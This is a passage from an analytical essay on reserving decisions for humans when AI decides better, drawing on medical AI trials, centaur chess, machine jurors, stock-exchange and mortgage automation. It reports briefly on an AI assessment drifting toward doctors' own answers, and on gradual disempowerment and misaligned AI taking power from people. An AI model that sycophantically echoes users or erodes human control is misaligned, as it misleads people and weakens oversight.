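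A 2024 trial of 50 American doctors found a similar gap with an older model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with access to the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

Better design can narrow the gap. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American doctors worked with a version of GPT-4 set up as a collaborator. The doctor and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then wrote a comparison of where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before consulting the AI and 85% when they consulted it from the start. Neither assisted group outscored the AI alone, which scored 90% according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results section. Either way,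 the difference between the AI and the assisted doctors was not statistically significant, but the AI's score came from only 30 answers, so the trial could easily have missed a modest difference.

All three trials used written cases, and Bentegeac and colleagues rightly say that their result cannot justify replacing doctors in practice. But it does pose a problem for reserving decisions for humans. The obvious way to close the gap is to teach doctors to accept the AI's answer more often. Their accuracy would then rise towards the AI's level, but they would change fewer outcomes. Taken far enough, the training that stops doctors from doing harm would leave only nominal compliance with the reservation.

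### How centaur chess lost its advantage

Most of these experiments paired people with one machine at a single point in time. Chess players teamed up with computers for about two decades while the machines kept improving. In 1998, a year after losing a match to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where each could consult a computer. A team of a human and a chess program, or engine, became known as a centaur.

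Centaurs, chess teams that combine people and engines, had an advantage at first. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. They used three ordinary computers and finished ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov attributed their success to method, because they knew which positions to make the engines examine more deeply and what to do when the engines chose different moves. The engines of the time also had well-known weaknesses that a good player could work around, such as in blocked positions where a plan takes many moves to succeed.

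Those weaknesses then shrank. The economist Tyler Cowen, a former New Jersey chess champion, praised centaur teams in his 2013 book *Average Is Over*, but that November he wrote that the human might soon add nothing. He may have been a little early, since centaurs still did well in a tournament in 2014, and players never agreed on when the human stopped helping. Engines have since become far stronger. In correspondence chess, where players can consult them for days, most top-level games now end in draws, so there is little left for a human to improve.

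Chess is close to the worst case for the human, because the engine has all the information about the position that the player has. A doctor or a judge often has information that the machine lacks. But chess shows that a human-machine team's advantage over the machine alone can be real but temporary. If a legislature reserves a decision for humans because human and machine do better together, that reason may stop being true while the law remains in force.

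### The MABA-MABA trap

Engineers have long drawn up lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at" (MABA-MABA). Such lists suggest that any fault in a machine can easily be fixed by adding a person who lacks it. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) say lawmakers fall into the "MABA-MABA trap" when they add a human to make up for an algorithm's weakness and forget that the human and algorithm together have faults of their own.

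The radiologists' double counting is a fault of this kind, because neither a radiologist nor an AI working alone could count the AI's evidence twice. Everett and colleagues found signs of another. The AI was told to analyse the case first, but when doctors pasted in their own answers along with the case, its supposedly independent assessment seemed to drift towards those answers. Such drift makes the assessment less useful as a second opinion than it appears.

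Crootof and colleagues accept human involvement but want lawmakers to say what the human is for, and then to regulate the whole system of person, machine and workplace, as regulators already do for railways and nuclear reactors. Besides correcting errors, they list roles that don't depend on the human being more accurate, such as protecting the dignity of the person affected or giving somebody responsibility for the result. But a rule justified only by accuracy has to meet the override condition, and few lawmakers check whether it does.

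### The best case for keeping the human

The override condition treats all errors as equally bad, but often they aren't. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton gives the example of a doctor and a machine both checking moles for skin cancer. Missing a cancer, which can kill, is worse than the nuisance of a needless biopsy. If it is 20 times as bad, overruling the machine to order a biopsy is worthwhile whenever the machine is wrong in more than one in 21 such cases. Overruling it to cancel a biopsy is worthwhile only if it is wrong in more than 20 in 21. The firm therefore suggests a biopsy if either the doctor or the machine detects a possible cancer, which increases total errors but reduces deadly ones.

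This seems to me the strongest argument for a human who is less accurate overall, but it supports only a power to add caution, not a general power to decide. There is little evidence that people use their discretion this way. When Angelova and colleagues counted only new violent crimes, or weighted offences by their cost to society, the judges looked no better than before. There is hardly any evidence either way on very rare disasters. An AI that makes a fatal mistake once in 10,000 cases would probably make none in a trial the size of the kidney study, which had 556 case evaluations.

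Another argument for keeping humans in charge of decisions is that every copy of a model makes the same errors. Loan officers make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one refuses may succeed with another. If every branch uses the same model, that applicant is refused everywhere. The software that underestimated the needs of Black patients shows that a single flaw can affect very many people. This is a good reason for independent checks but a weaker one for having a human decide every case, since checking a sample may be enough. If a flaw affects 1% of decisions, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Reviewers would still have to recognise the flaw, but they could spend an hour on each file, which an officer with two hundred files a day cannot do.

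Deliberate attacks are similar. Invisible changes to a medical image can reverse a model's reading but would not fool a radiologist. This does not show that a radiologist who has already seen the model's confident answer would overrule it, let alone that she would do so without also overruling it on many images no one has tampered with.

The remaining proposal is to give people only the cases where they do better. Vaccaro and colleagues found just three experiments that divided the work between human and AI in advance. On average the combination beat either alone, but the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Debevoise & Plimpton describe a study in which AI sorted mammograms into clearly normal, uncertain and clearly cancerous. Radiologists read the last two groups without knowing which was which, and a warning appeared if they dismissed a scan that the AI had marked as clearly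 cancerous. The study indicated that this could reduce both missed cancers and false alarms. A radiologist still saw every scan, so such a scheme could satisfy a strict rule reserving the decision for humans. But the firm says AI tools often did worse than doctors at reading mammograms, and one would expect a human working with AI to do well in that situation.

Agarwal and colleagues studied an AI that outperformed most radiologists, and used their results to work out whether each X-ray was best assigned to the AI, to a radiologist, or to a radiologist with the AI's help. For one common type of lung finding, radiologists took part in only 51% of cases even when a missed diagnosis was extremely harmful, and in most of those they did better without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI decided the rest alone. Radiologists still have a real role under this scheme because they outperformed the AI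 where its predictions were uncertain, but a law requiring a radiologist to decide every case would forbid it. A legislature that wanted to allow the scheme would have to exempt cases in which the AI is confident, and would face pressure to widen the exemption each time a better model was justifiably confident about more of them.

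## Reasons for a human decision that do not depend on accuracy

If a legislature reserves a decision for humans because it expects them to decide better, the rule loses its justification once a machine outperforms them and they can no longer improve on its results. But many people would want humans to decide certain matters even if the results were somewhat worse. The third premise of the argument against survival is that no reason for this preference justifies accepting worse results.

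One way to find out whether someone's reason for reserving a decision for humans depends on accuracy is to ask whether she would drop the rule if she learned that a machine decided better. Someone who defends human loan officers because they know the local businesses ought to say yes, while someone who thinks citizens should choose their own government would say no.

### The machine juror

Suppose a machine could replace the jury in criminal trials and, given the same evidence, was provably more accurate than any human jury. (Nobody could prove this today, because courts seldom learn for certain who was guilty.) As an invented example, take 1,000 trials in which 800 defendants are guilty and 200 are innocent. Human juries convict 10 of the innocent and acquit 80 of the guilty, while the machine convicts one and acquits eight. Keeping human juries would then mean nine more wrongful convictions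 and 72 more wrongful acquittals per 1,000 trials, and any reason for keeping them has to be important enough to justify those extra errors.

Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), examined the possible reasons one at a time. He had in mind predictions that governments make in large numbers, such as those used in bail and welfare decisions, and he thought the technology could not handle many trials. He expected the American constitutional right to a jury to rule out a machine verdict on guilt, but he did not think this settled whether such a right is justified. The machine juror is therefore a harder test of his arguments than the cases he chose.

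### Someone to hold responsible

If a decision ruins somebody's life, it seems that a person should have to answer for it, and nobody can shame or punish a machine in a way that matters. One objection is that the people who built, bought and authorised the machine can answer for it, and unlike a clerk who made one mistake, they can correct the fault in every later case. A defender of human deciders can reply that when a developer, a vendor and a ministry share responsibility, nobody tends to end up with it, whereas everyone knows who signed the order. This is a good reason for a human decider only if the person who signed could realistically have decided otherwise, because if she couldn't, she takes the blame for the machine's decision.

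Responsibility is a weak argument for keeping juries. Jurors deliberate in secret and give no reasons, and English and American courts cannot punish them for reaching the wrong verdict. Replacing them with a machine whose record anyone could inspect might well make verdicts more accountable. Huq points out that officials also give no reasons for many other decisions, including police stops and the US Supreme Court's refusals to hear appeals. Responsibility is a better argument for keeping judges and military commanders, who act under their own names and can lose their posts.

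### A hearing before another person

Many people also think a person facing punishment should be able to explain himself to another human. Huq distinguishes the value of taking part for its own sake from the value of giving reasons that might change the result.

Huq doubts that human deciders do much for people's dignity. In an overloaded court or welfare office, the decider may be someone who "rapidly, perhaps summarily, ranks you", and who may simply dislike you. An impersonal machine could be less humiliating. He also suspects that the wish for a human comes partly from habit, and that the next generation may find machine decisions unremarkable. Some people want a human because a human might show mercy, but Huq replies that nobody has a right to mercy.

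Huq examines the value of giving reasons through the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only because one conscientious employee looked into it. Huq would rather correct the data for everyone than rely on a right to human review to help people like her. He argues that undeserving applicants will appeal too, that reviewers can't reliably tell them from deserving ones, and that wealth and education may determine who appeals at all. He also cites American federal sentencing, where differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, and in some places nearly doubled, after the Supreme Court freed judges from binding guidelines in 2005. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since Huq concedes that differing sentences are not necessarily wrong.

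The systems he described applied a formula to a file, but a language model can now respond to a defendant's story with questions, and its replies can seem kind. In the four experiments of *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), participants rated AI-written replies as more compassionate than human ones and preferred them. However, they were judging replies to other people's troubles, so the results may not apply to defendants at their own trials.

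A defendant tried by a machine juror is not judged by people who might one day be in the same position. That seems a real loss, but an innocent defendant might gladly accept it if it made prison ten times less likely. A court could also have a judge who listens to the defendant and explains the verdict but cannot change it.

People also worry that a machine would judge a defendant by statistics about others like him. Huq illustrates the possible problem with a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend who walks past believes it because she sees it. Both beliefs may be true, but only the friend's would have been different if the screen had been red. Punishment deters crime only if verdicts depend in this way on what the defendant did. Huq accepts the distinction for findings about the past, but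 a machine can examine evidence about the individual, as the machine juror does. The objection therefore doesn't apply to the machine juror, though it would apply to a machine that convicted people based on their age and address, however accurate it was.

### When deciding is the point

Cancelling an election would take something from the voters even if a machine could predict every citizen's vote exactly, because an election gives the winner authority to govern. It also makes little sense to call the machine more accurate than the electorate, since the correct result is whatever the electorate chooses. People disagree about what a good government is, and voting is how they settle the matter peacefully. This is a reply to the objection that elections are valuable only because they tend to produce good governments, and that a machine might pick better ones.

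Accuracy matters in a trial because there is usually a fact about whether the defendant did it. Serving on a jury may make people better citizens, but that benefit is hard to justify to innocent prisoners whom a more accurate machine would have acquitted. The case for human jurors is stronger when they must decide whether conduct was reasonable, or whether the law deserves to be enforced at all. In 1670 a London jury refused to convict the Quaker William Penn of unlawful assembly for preaching in the street, even though the court locked the jurors up without food. A machine juror that applied the law as the judge stated it would have convicted him, and would have counted as more accurate.

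### People must set the aims

Cary Coglianese, who discusses Huq's article in The Regulatory Review, agrees with most of it but repeats Huq's concession that machines may do worse at fundamental choices of value. The machine juror depends on such a choice because, as with missed cancers and needless biopsies, the right threshold depends on how much worse one error is than the other. If convicting an innocent person is *r* times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the machine should convict only if the probability of guilt exceeds *r* / (1 + *r*). No one can work out what *r* should be from the evidence in a trial. The old maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer gives *r* = 10 and a threshold of about 91%. If *r* is 100, the threshold is about 99%.

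But people could choose *r* once, by statute, just as they can choose in advance what a machine should predict. One reply is that lawmakers cannot state all their aims in advance. They use words like "reasonable" and "dishonest", and those who decide cases work out what these mean as new situations arise. Huq grants that leaving the law's aims partly open lets the law develop and gives someone a chance to second-guess the lawmakers, but he thinks other institutions could do this just as well. Perhaps human juries could hear unfamiliar kinds of case and the machine could handle the rest. Far fewer decisions would then be reserved for humans, and the number would fall further as unfamiliar cases became routine.

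### Keeping power dependent on cooperation

The reasons so far concern what a human decider does for the defendant or the law. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is about what happens to a whole society that no longer needs people. Its argument has six claims.

1. Economies, states and other large social systems serve human interests fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.

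2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems depend on human work and thought. A government that needs soldiers and taxpayers has a reason to look after them.

3. If AI takes over that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.

4. Some systems already reward results that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.

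5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can make the others worse. A company that grows rich can, for example, use its money to change the rules that govern it.

6. If the drift continues, people may lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and in the end perhaps even the means to survive.

Replacing human decision-makers with machines can remove a safeguard even if every decision improves. A ministry that replaces a thousand officials with a machine that decides better also loses a thousand people who might have refused an unlawful order. Competition could lead firms to replace people in the same way, even if nobody wanted the overall result.

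A government that wants to imprison its critics by jury trial needs a new group of ordinary people to agree at each trial. If machines served as jurors, it would need only to control the machine. Designers could build the machine to resist political pressure, but that resistance would then depend on whoever maintains it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) makes a similar point about laws that protect people from much more capable AI. If an AI enforces those laws, people's safety depends on whether that AI cares about them.

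Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* is the most damaging published criticism of the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper. He argues that the convincing versions of the paper's argument either rely on misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't want what its users want, or end with a few people holding most of the power. In his view, if AI is aligned, people will still own the companies and machines even after human wages vanish, and governments can tax AI systems' income. The heads of the leading states and AI companies can ask truthful AI advisers whether they are about to lose control, and since there are only a few dozen of them, they should be able to coordinate to prevent it. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He adds that handing decisions to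 aligned AI could be very good, since humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that a gradual process would leave time to respond.

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, responds to the related idea that everyone could have a personal AI aligned to them. He thinks this would help only marginally, because states and corporations pursue goals of their own. The people formally in charge of an institution may also have little control over it. British officials, for example, collect taxes in the name of the King, who has almost no say in how the money is spent. English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, though, so this doesn't look like a case of gradual, unnoticed loss.

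Others doubt that people would let it happen. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out the possibility that people would notice and organise against it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) makes a similar reply from a legal perspective, that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. These are good reasons to expect people to resist, but not to assume they will succeed. Some institutions protect a weaker party by making conflict costly, and *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* argues that they last only while that cost stays large relative to what the stronger party can produce.

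Davidson's criticism weakens the prediction that everyone loses power more than it weakens the case for human jurors. Most people would have reason to fear a world in which a few dozen others hold power, and juries exist partly to restrain the powerful. But this argument covers far fewer decisions than the law now reserves for humans. It applies to a soldier, whose refusal to fire on a crowd may bring down a government, but not to a loan officer, who restrains nobody powerful by refusing an applicant. The freedom to refuse can also protect injustice. In 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi acquitted the men who had murdered Emmett Till, a 14-year-old Black boy.

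Huq is sympathetic to worries about power but thinks an individual right to a human decision is a poor remedy, because scattered individuals rarely use their rights in ways that shift power. That seems right, and it suggests that if a decision is reserved for humans in order to limit power, the reservation should apply whether or not anyone asks for it. Huq does allow that there might be an obligation to keep a human in control of armed drones if this reduced their use without seriously harming a war effort.

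### A right to the machine

Huq rejects each general justification for a right to a human decision and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. People could challenge a system that was inaccurate, discriminatory or failed to protect their privacy, but they couldn't demand that a human redo their case. Coglianese calls this a right to a better decision. He notes that eBay uses an automated tool to settle disputes between buyers and sellers, and that customers who have used it are apparently more likely to return to eBay than those who never had a dispute.

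Lobel proposes a right to demand automation where it outperforms people and a duty to deploy it, and she would prohibit human intervention in some circumstances. Aviation already has a similar rule, since aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if they use autopilot and their instruments are accurate enough. She wants lawmakers to compare humans and machines on performance, scale and access, opacity, how easily one can trace failures, prospects for improvement, and liability. These criteria are much better than accuracy alone, but they leave out whether the state needs anyone's cooperation to use force. A machine juror would probably beat a human one on her criteria, and a court that kept human jurors would then be failing in its duty to automate.

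A compromise would be to let each defendant choose between a human jury and the machine. In the example above, an innocent defendant should choose the machine, because it has a 0.5% chance of convicting him, compared with 5% for a jury. A guilty defendant should choose the jury, because it has a 10% chance of acquitting him, compared with 1% for the machine. Jurors would soon realise that most of the defendants they saw were guilty, and would convict more readily. The judge could tell them to ignore the defendant's choice, and some innocent people would still choose a jury because they distrusted the machine. Even so, the right to a human jury could lose much of its value, even though defendants would still legally have it.

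### What the public wants

Voters might keep human deciders whatever legal scholars conclude. In *Me vs. the machine?* (2025), 283 people rated whether they would rather get advice from an AI (0) or a human (100), and the average over ten topics was about 63. They preferred AI only for technology, and preferred humans most strongly for dating and relationships. This preference for human advice is clear but moderate, and it may not extend to binding decisions.

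Participants in *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026) considered decisions about prison, jobs and mortgages, among others. They valued human deciders for noticing individual circumstances, recognising grey areas and drawing on experience. These reasons largely reflect a belief that humans decide better, so evidence to the contrary ought to weaken the preference for human deciders.

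It is uncertain whether people still prefer a human decision when they know that AI decides better. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* cites experiments in which people preferred human judgment even where algorithms outperformed it, and others in which people preferred the algorithm. The review *Understanding Users’ Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Applications* describes work by Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, who found that people pay less attention to differences in performance when the medical provider is an AI. They attribute this to a fear that AI will neglect what is unique about each patient. Lobel reports experiments in which patients gave up better care to have a human decide. Telling people that the machine is better therefore does not always remove the preference. According to *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?* (2026),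 aversion to algorithms also varies with the stakes and with how subjective the task seems. A jury's verdict has high stakes and is partly a matter of judgment.

Huq recounts that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes after pressure from residents, and the people who took over found far fewer defective pipes. Public pressure could also end the use of a machine juror after a single bad verdict, because people tend to judge an AI's mistake more harshly than the same mistake by a human. The public might turn against the machine for convicting one innocent person, even if human juries had convicted ten.

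## How competition removes human deciders without any change in the rules

People who say in surveys that they would rather have a human decide may still take a cheaper loan that a machine approved. If enough of them do, human deciders can disappear without any change in the law. This is the core of the fourth premise of the argument against survival, that those who keep human deciders lose to those who do not.

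Competition can remove human deciders without anyone ordering it. Suppose no law specifies who must decide on loans, and some banks automate the decision. Banks that keep their loan officers charge slightly more and answer more slowly, so they lose a few customers each quarter. Some of them shrink, some sell to a rival, and the rest dismiss their loan officers to cut costs. Managers face this pressure whether or not they think loan officers are valuable.

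### A simple model of selection

Let *h* be the share of lending that human officers decide. The odds of a loan being one of theirs are *h* / (1 − *h*), so a share of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. If the odds shrink by a fixed fraction *s* each quarter, then after *t* quarters

*h*ₜ / (1 − *h*ₜ) = (1 − *s*)ᵗ × *h*₀ / (1 − *h*₀)

The human share falls from 90% to 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, in about 11 years if *s* is 5% and about two and a half years if *s* is 20%. Population geneticists use the same equation for a gene whose carriers leave slightly fewer offspring.

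The fraction *s* depends on how fast the two kinds of lending grow relative to each other. If lending by human officers stays level while automated lending grows by 5.3% a quarter, *s* is 5%. The officers could therefore be lending as much as ever when their share drops below half. The decline also looks slow at first. With *s* at 5%, the human share takes about four years to fall from 90% to 80%, but later falls from 60% to 40% in the same time.

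In the model, *s* never changes and any customer might move. If some customers insist on a human, or humans are better at some kinds of loan, the human share will level off above zero. A law that every lender must obey should bring *s* close to zero, since no lender can then gain customers by dropping its officers. But a bank whose officers sign after three seconds will still undercut a bank whose officers read the file, so competition can favour nominal compliance with the law.

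### When a technology is hard to refuse

Historians of technology have long disagreed about how freely societies choose their technologies. Those who stress choice often say that technology only opens a door. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on this dispute. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he replied that military and economic competition "forces us through".

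In Dafoe's account, a group can ignore a new technology until a rival uses it to gain an advantage. The group must then adopt the technology or lose resources to the rival. His main example is Japan, whose rulers gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, though historians dispute how far Japan gave guns up. The old order lasted more than two centuries. Then in 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships and demanded trade, and within about 15 years a revolution had produced a government determined to modernise.

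Competition has this effect only when the technology gives its users an advantage in something the groups compete over and those users can reach the groups that refuse it. For a long time, the sea kept such users from reaching Japan. Economic pressure can be enough without any threat of force. Dafoe cites the historian Thomas Hughes's example of Britain's small local power stations, which Hughes thought suited the country's idea of democracy. Britain kept them until around the Second World War, when they became too expensive and the country moved towards a national grid.

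A group can also change before it loses, because people can foresee the loss. Dafoe compares this to testing a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building the plane and watching it crash. Similarly, a bank can automate because of what happened to another bank.

Dafoe also says that military competition has declined greatly, which may leave modern societies more room to choose. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that rivalry between states still matters, because leaders adopt new technology faster when they fear attack or coercion.

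The account is easier to apply afterwards than in advance, because if a human decider survives, one can always say that the pressure was too weak. Industries with figures on how quickly people were replaced are more useful to study, since one can also ask what effect the rules had at the time.

### The New York trading floor

For most of the twentieth century, people on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) handled most trades in its listed shares. The exchange assigned each stock to a specialist, who ran a continuous auction, matched buyers with sellers, and bought or sold on his own account when one side was missing. Floor brokers carried out clients' orders and used their judgment about when to trade. *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2007) reports that in the traditional auction a specialist had to execute each trade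 by hand. That requirement comes close to reserving a decision for humans, though it was the exchange's own rule and the exchange could change it.

Machines took over the small orders first. In 1976 the exchange began to accept orders for 100 shares electronically, and later allowed larger ones. In 2000 it introduced automatic execution, without a specialist, for some orders of up to 1,099 shares. In 2002 it began to show traders elsewhere the list of waiting orders, which made being on the floor less useful. In 2003 a computer took over the specialists' job of posting the best current prices. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, Hendershott used this last change as a natural experiment and found that it narrowed the spread between buying and selling prices for large companies' shares. The spread is a cost to anyone who wants to trade at once.

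People on the floor accounted for 70% of the exchange's trading volume in 1990–91, 55% in 1997, slightly over 20% in June 2006 and less than 10% by the middle of 2007. In the model's terms, the odds shrank by about 2.5% a quarter between 1991 and 1997, and by nearly 20% a quarter in the year to mid-2007. So *s* was not constant but rose with each change that made the machines more useful.

The last and steepest part of the fall followed a change in federal rules. An older rule had kept other markets from trading at a worse price than the best one quoted on the NYSE, even though a trader who wanted the NYSE's price had to wait for a human to respond. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) replaced that rule with the Order Protection Rule, which protected a quote only if traders could get it immediately and automatically. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market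 Structure* (2010), nearly everyone who commented on the protection of manual quotes thought it badly out of date.

The NYSE responded with its Hybrid Market, which it introduced stock by stock between October 2006 and January 2007. Automatic execution became the default, and the size limit for automatic orders rose from 1,099 shares to a million. The exchange gave three reasons: many customers wanted speed, it expected volumes to keep growing, and the new rule protected only fast markets.

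The NYSE lost most of its market share even though it automated. The SEC reports that the exchange handled 79.1% of trading in its listed stocks in January 2005 and 25.1% in October 2009, which means the odds of a trade taking place there fell by about 12% a quarter. Over the same period, its average time to execute a small order fell from 10.1 seconds to 0.7, but many other markets were also fast. If people on the floor had still handled a tenth of the exchange's volume in late 2009, they would have handled about 2.5% of all trading in those stocks.

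Brokerage and specialist firms cut their floor staff as the Hybrid Market came in, and the exchange closed parts of the floor. In 2008 it abolished the specialist's post and created "designated market makers", who have fewer privileges and trade mostly by computer.

The trading floor lost out to automation even though it was better in some respects. Hendershott and Moulton compared 500 NYSE stocks with 500 similar stocks on Nasdaq, a rival exchange that had automated long before. When the Hybrid Market reached a stock, the spread widened and short-lived price swings grew, and neither effect went away over the full year they studied. They think this happened because people on a trading floor meet every day, so a specialist could punish a broker who exploited inside knowledge by giving him worse deals later, which nobody can do to an anonymous computer. *Automation, speed, and stock market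 quality* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2011), the later version of the study, confirms that immediate trading became more expensive but also finds that prices came to reflect information more efficiently.

The floor also had faults. Its members could see an order and act last, which let them profit at the expense of investors elsewhere, and regulators had investigated specialists for abusing their position. But its advantages matter for the argument against survival, because machines could replace the specialists by being better at what the customers with the most business wanted, which was speed, without beating them on every measure, or even on cost. A professional trader who splits a large order into hundreds of small ones, or buys one stock while selling another, cannot wait ten seconds for each trade.

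Humans kept some of the unusual work. Specialists still ran the opening and closing auctions by hand, and 43 stocks that traded in small lots, such as Berkshire Hathaway at about $100,000 a share, stayed out of the Hybrid Market at first. If a price moved too quickly, automatic execution stopped and the human auction took over. Automatic trading was initially available 98.9% of the time, and in February 2007 the exchange loosened the limits so that the human auction would take over less often. Designated market makers still oversee the opening and closing auctions, but the exchange operated without its trading floor for two months in 2020, when the pandemic closed it.

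The SEC voted on 11 June 2026 to propose abolishing the 2005 rule, according to WilmerHale's *The SEC Takes Aim at the Trade-Through Rule* (2026). Gillison's *Wall Street regulator proposes to scrap ‘order protection rule’* (2026) reports that the vote was unanimous and that the SEC regards the rule as costly and no longer necessary. Gayed's *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (2026) reports that an SEC official expects abolition in the first quarter of 2027. Abolition would end the protection of automated quotes without restoring it for manual ones. It would not bring back the human deciders the rule helped to remove, because there is hardly a manual market left.

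### From the single trade to the whole market

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and then mostly recovered. The SEC said at a public meeting the next month that for 20 minutes the markets had failed at their essential task of finding prices. Some shares in large companies sold for a penny, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades.

Beunza and Millo (2015) studied the NYSE's automation between 2003 and 2012 in *Blended Automation*. They argue that the exchange's design, which kept the floor's network of intermediaries, proved more resilient in the crash. This fits the evidence that people on the floor dampened price swings. These findings could support bringing people back, but the NYSE could not slow the whole market by slowing its own trading. The 2005 rule did not protect quotes that needed a human, so other markets could trade past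 the NYSE at much worse prices while its auctions were in manual mode.

Regulators introduced pauses in trading when prices moved sharply, but did not restore human control over individual trades. From June 2010, new rules required all exchanges to pause trading in a large company's stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Price bands, outside which nobody may trade a stock, replaced these pauses from 2013. Separate market-wide halts, which date from the crash of 1987, stopped trading four times in March 2020. The SEC also proposed a single record of trading across all markets and reporting requirements for large traders, so officials could see who had done what.

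People therefore decide how far prices may move, and computers apply the limits. This gives people real control, though not over each trade, and it may well prevent more harm than a specialist at each post could. The halts are relevant to the future of decisions reserved for humans because they have lasted in one of the most competitive industries in the world. They delay traders, and an exchange that could ignore them might attract business in a panic. No exchange can, because the same halt applies to every exchange at once.

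### Mortgages

Underwriting means deciding whether to lend to or insure someone, and on what terms. In the early 1990s, human underwriters decided most American mortgage applications by following written guidelines, many of them from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. Under manual underwriting, one major mark against an applicant often meant refusal, according to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006).

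Credit scores, which turn a person's borrowing history into a number, came first. In 1992 Freddie Mac published evidence that general credit scores predicted mortgage default, and it encouraged human underwriters to use them. In 1995 it released Loan Prospector, which used a statistical formula to combine many facts about an applicant, and Fannie Mae released Desktop Underwriter around the same time. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics*, note that early versions of Desktop Underwriter simply applied Fannie Mae's existing manual rules. The mortgage company Countrywide had introduced its own system in 1993. Its developers watched expert underwriters and copied their decisions, mainly so that each employee could handle more loans.

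The best direct comparison of human and machine underwriting is in *Automated Underwriting* (2003) by Gates, Waldron and Zorn, who worked for Freddie Mac. They took about 1,000 loans from 1993 and 1994 that human underwriters had assessed, ran the same applications through two versions of the Loan Prospector software, and checked which borrowers later fell at least 90 days behind. Lenders had made all of these loans, even those the underwriters had doubts about, so all the outcomes were known. The averages below combine the groups they report.

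| Who approved the loans | Share approved | Rate of serious late payment among approved loans (average for all loans = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Human underwriters | 52% | 1.03 |
| Loan Prospector, 1995 version | 45% | 0.21 |
| Loan Prospector, 2000 version | 87% | 0.70 |

The loans that the underwriters approved did no better than average, and so no better than the loans they had doubts about. Loans that the underwriters approved but the 1995 version did not went wrong at 1.75 times the average rate. For the 2000 version, the figure was 3.52 times the average. The 2000 version approved far more people than the underwriters did, and the loans it approved were still safer.

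Freddie Mac's staff were testing their own company's product, and the sample was small. The loans came from a programme for affordable housing, where underwriters may have been stretching their usual standards. The 2000 version could also draw on years of experience that nobody had in 1993. Even so, the gap is wide and consistent with the older research on clinical judgment and actuarial prediction.

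Lenders automated slowly at first. In the first half of 1997 they put less than a quarter of eligible loans through the two systems. A Loan Prospector approval had cost about $400 in late 1995, and in 1997 even a lender who said "We love LP" complained that it still did not pay for itself. Use grew when falling interest rates led huge numbers of people to refinance. During the previous boom, in 1992 and 1993, approved loans had taken two months to close on average, and lenders had struggled to hire enough underwriters. With the systems, they could handle a boom without hiring. Use of the two systems reached just over 60% by 2001. Gates and colleagues report that by 2003 Fannie Mae put the saving at up to $1,500 a loan.

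Speed mattered less than advertised. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared early users with similar lenders and found that automation cut the time from application to closing by only about two days, because most of the work of completing a mortgage lies outside underwriting. Automation helped lenders more by lowering costs, helping them cope with booms and letting them lend to people whom the manual rules would have turned away. Manual guidelines usually limited debt payments to 36% of income, while Loan Prospector sometimes accepted as much as 72% from borrowers who were strong in other respects.

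No American law had reserved the decision for a human underwriter. Politicians worried about automated underwriting, and Senator Carol Moseley Braun asked both companies for written assurances that it would be good for borrowers. But concern about racial discrimination by human underwriters led to calls for more objective decisions, which favored automation. The companies' buying power probably mattered more than either concern. A lender who got an "accept" from Loan Prospector knew that Freddie Mac would buy the loan, and no human underwriter could promise that with the same certainty.

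The companies' rules also required people to underwrite some loans. If Loan Prospector returned "caution" instead of "accept", a human had to underwrite the loan before Freddie Mac would buy it. *The Effect of Automated Underwriting on the Profitability of Mortgage Securitization* (Passmore and Sparks, 1997) gives an economic reason for this division of work: automation makes low-risk applicants cheap to identify and process, but may save little on high-risk ones. The Minneapolis Fed's *AU Borrowing Costs and the Profitability of Mortgage Origination* describes a 1996 forecast that newcomers with no mortgage experience could use the systems to compete, leaving professional underwriters with a smaller role.

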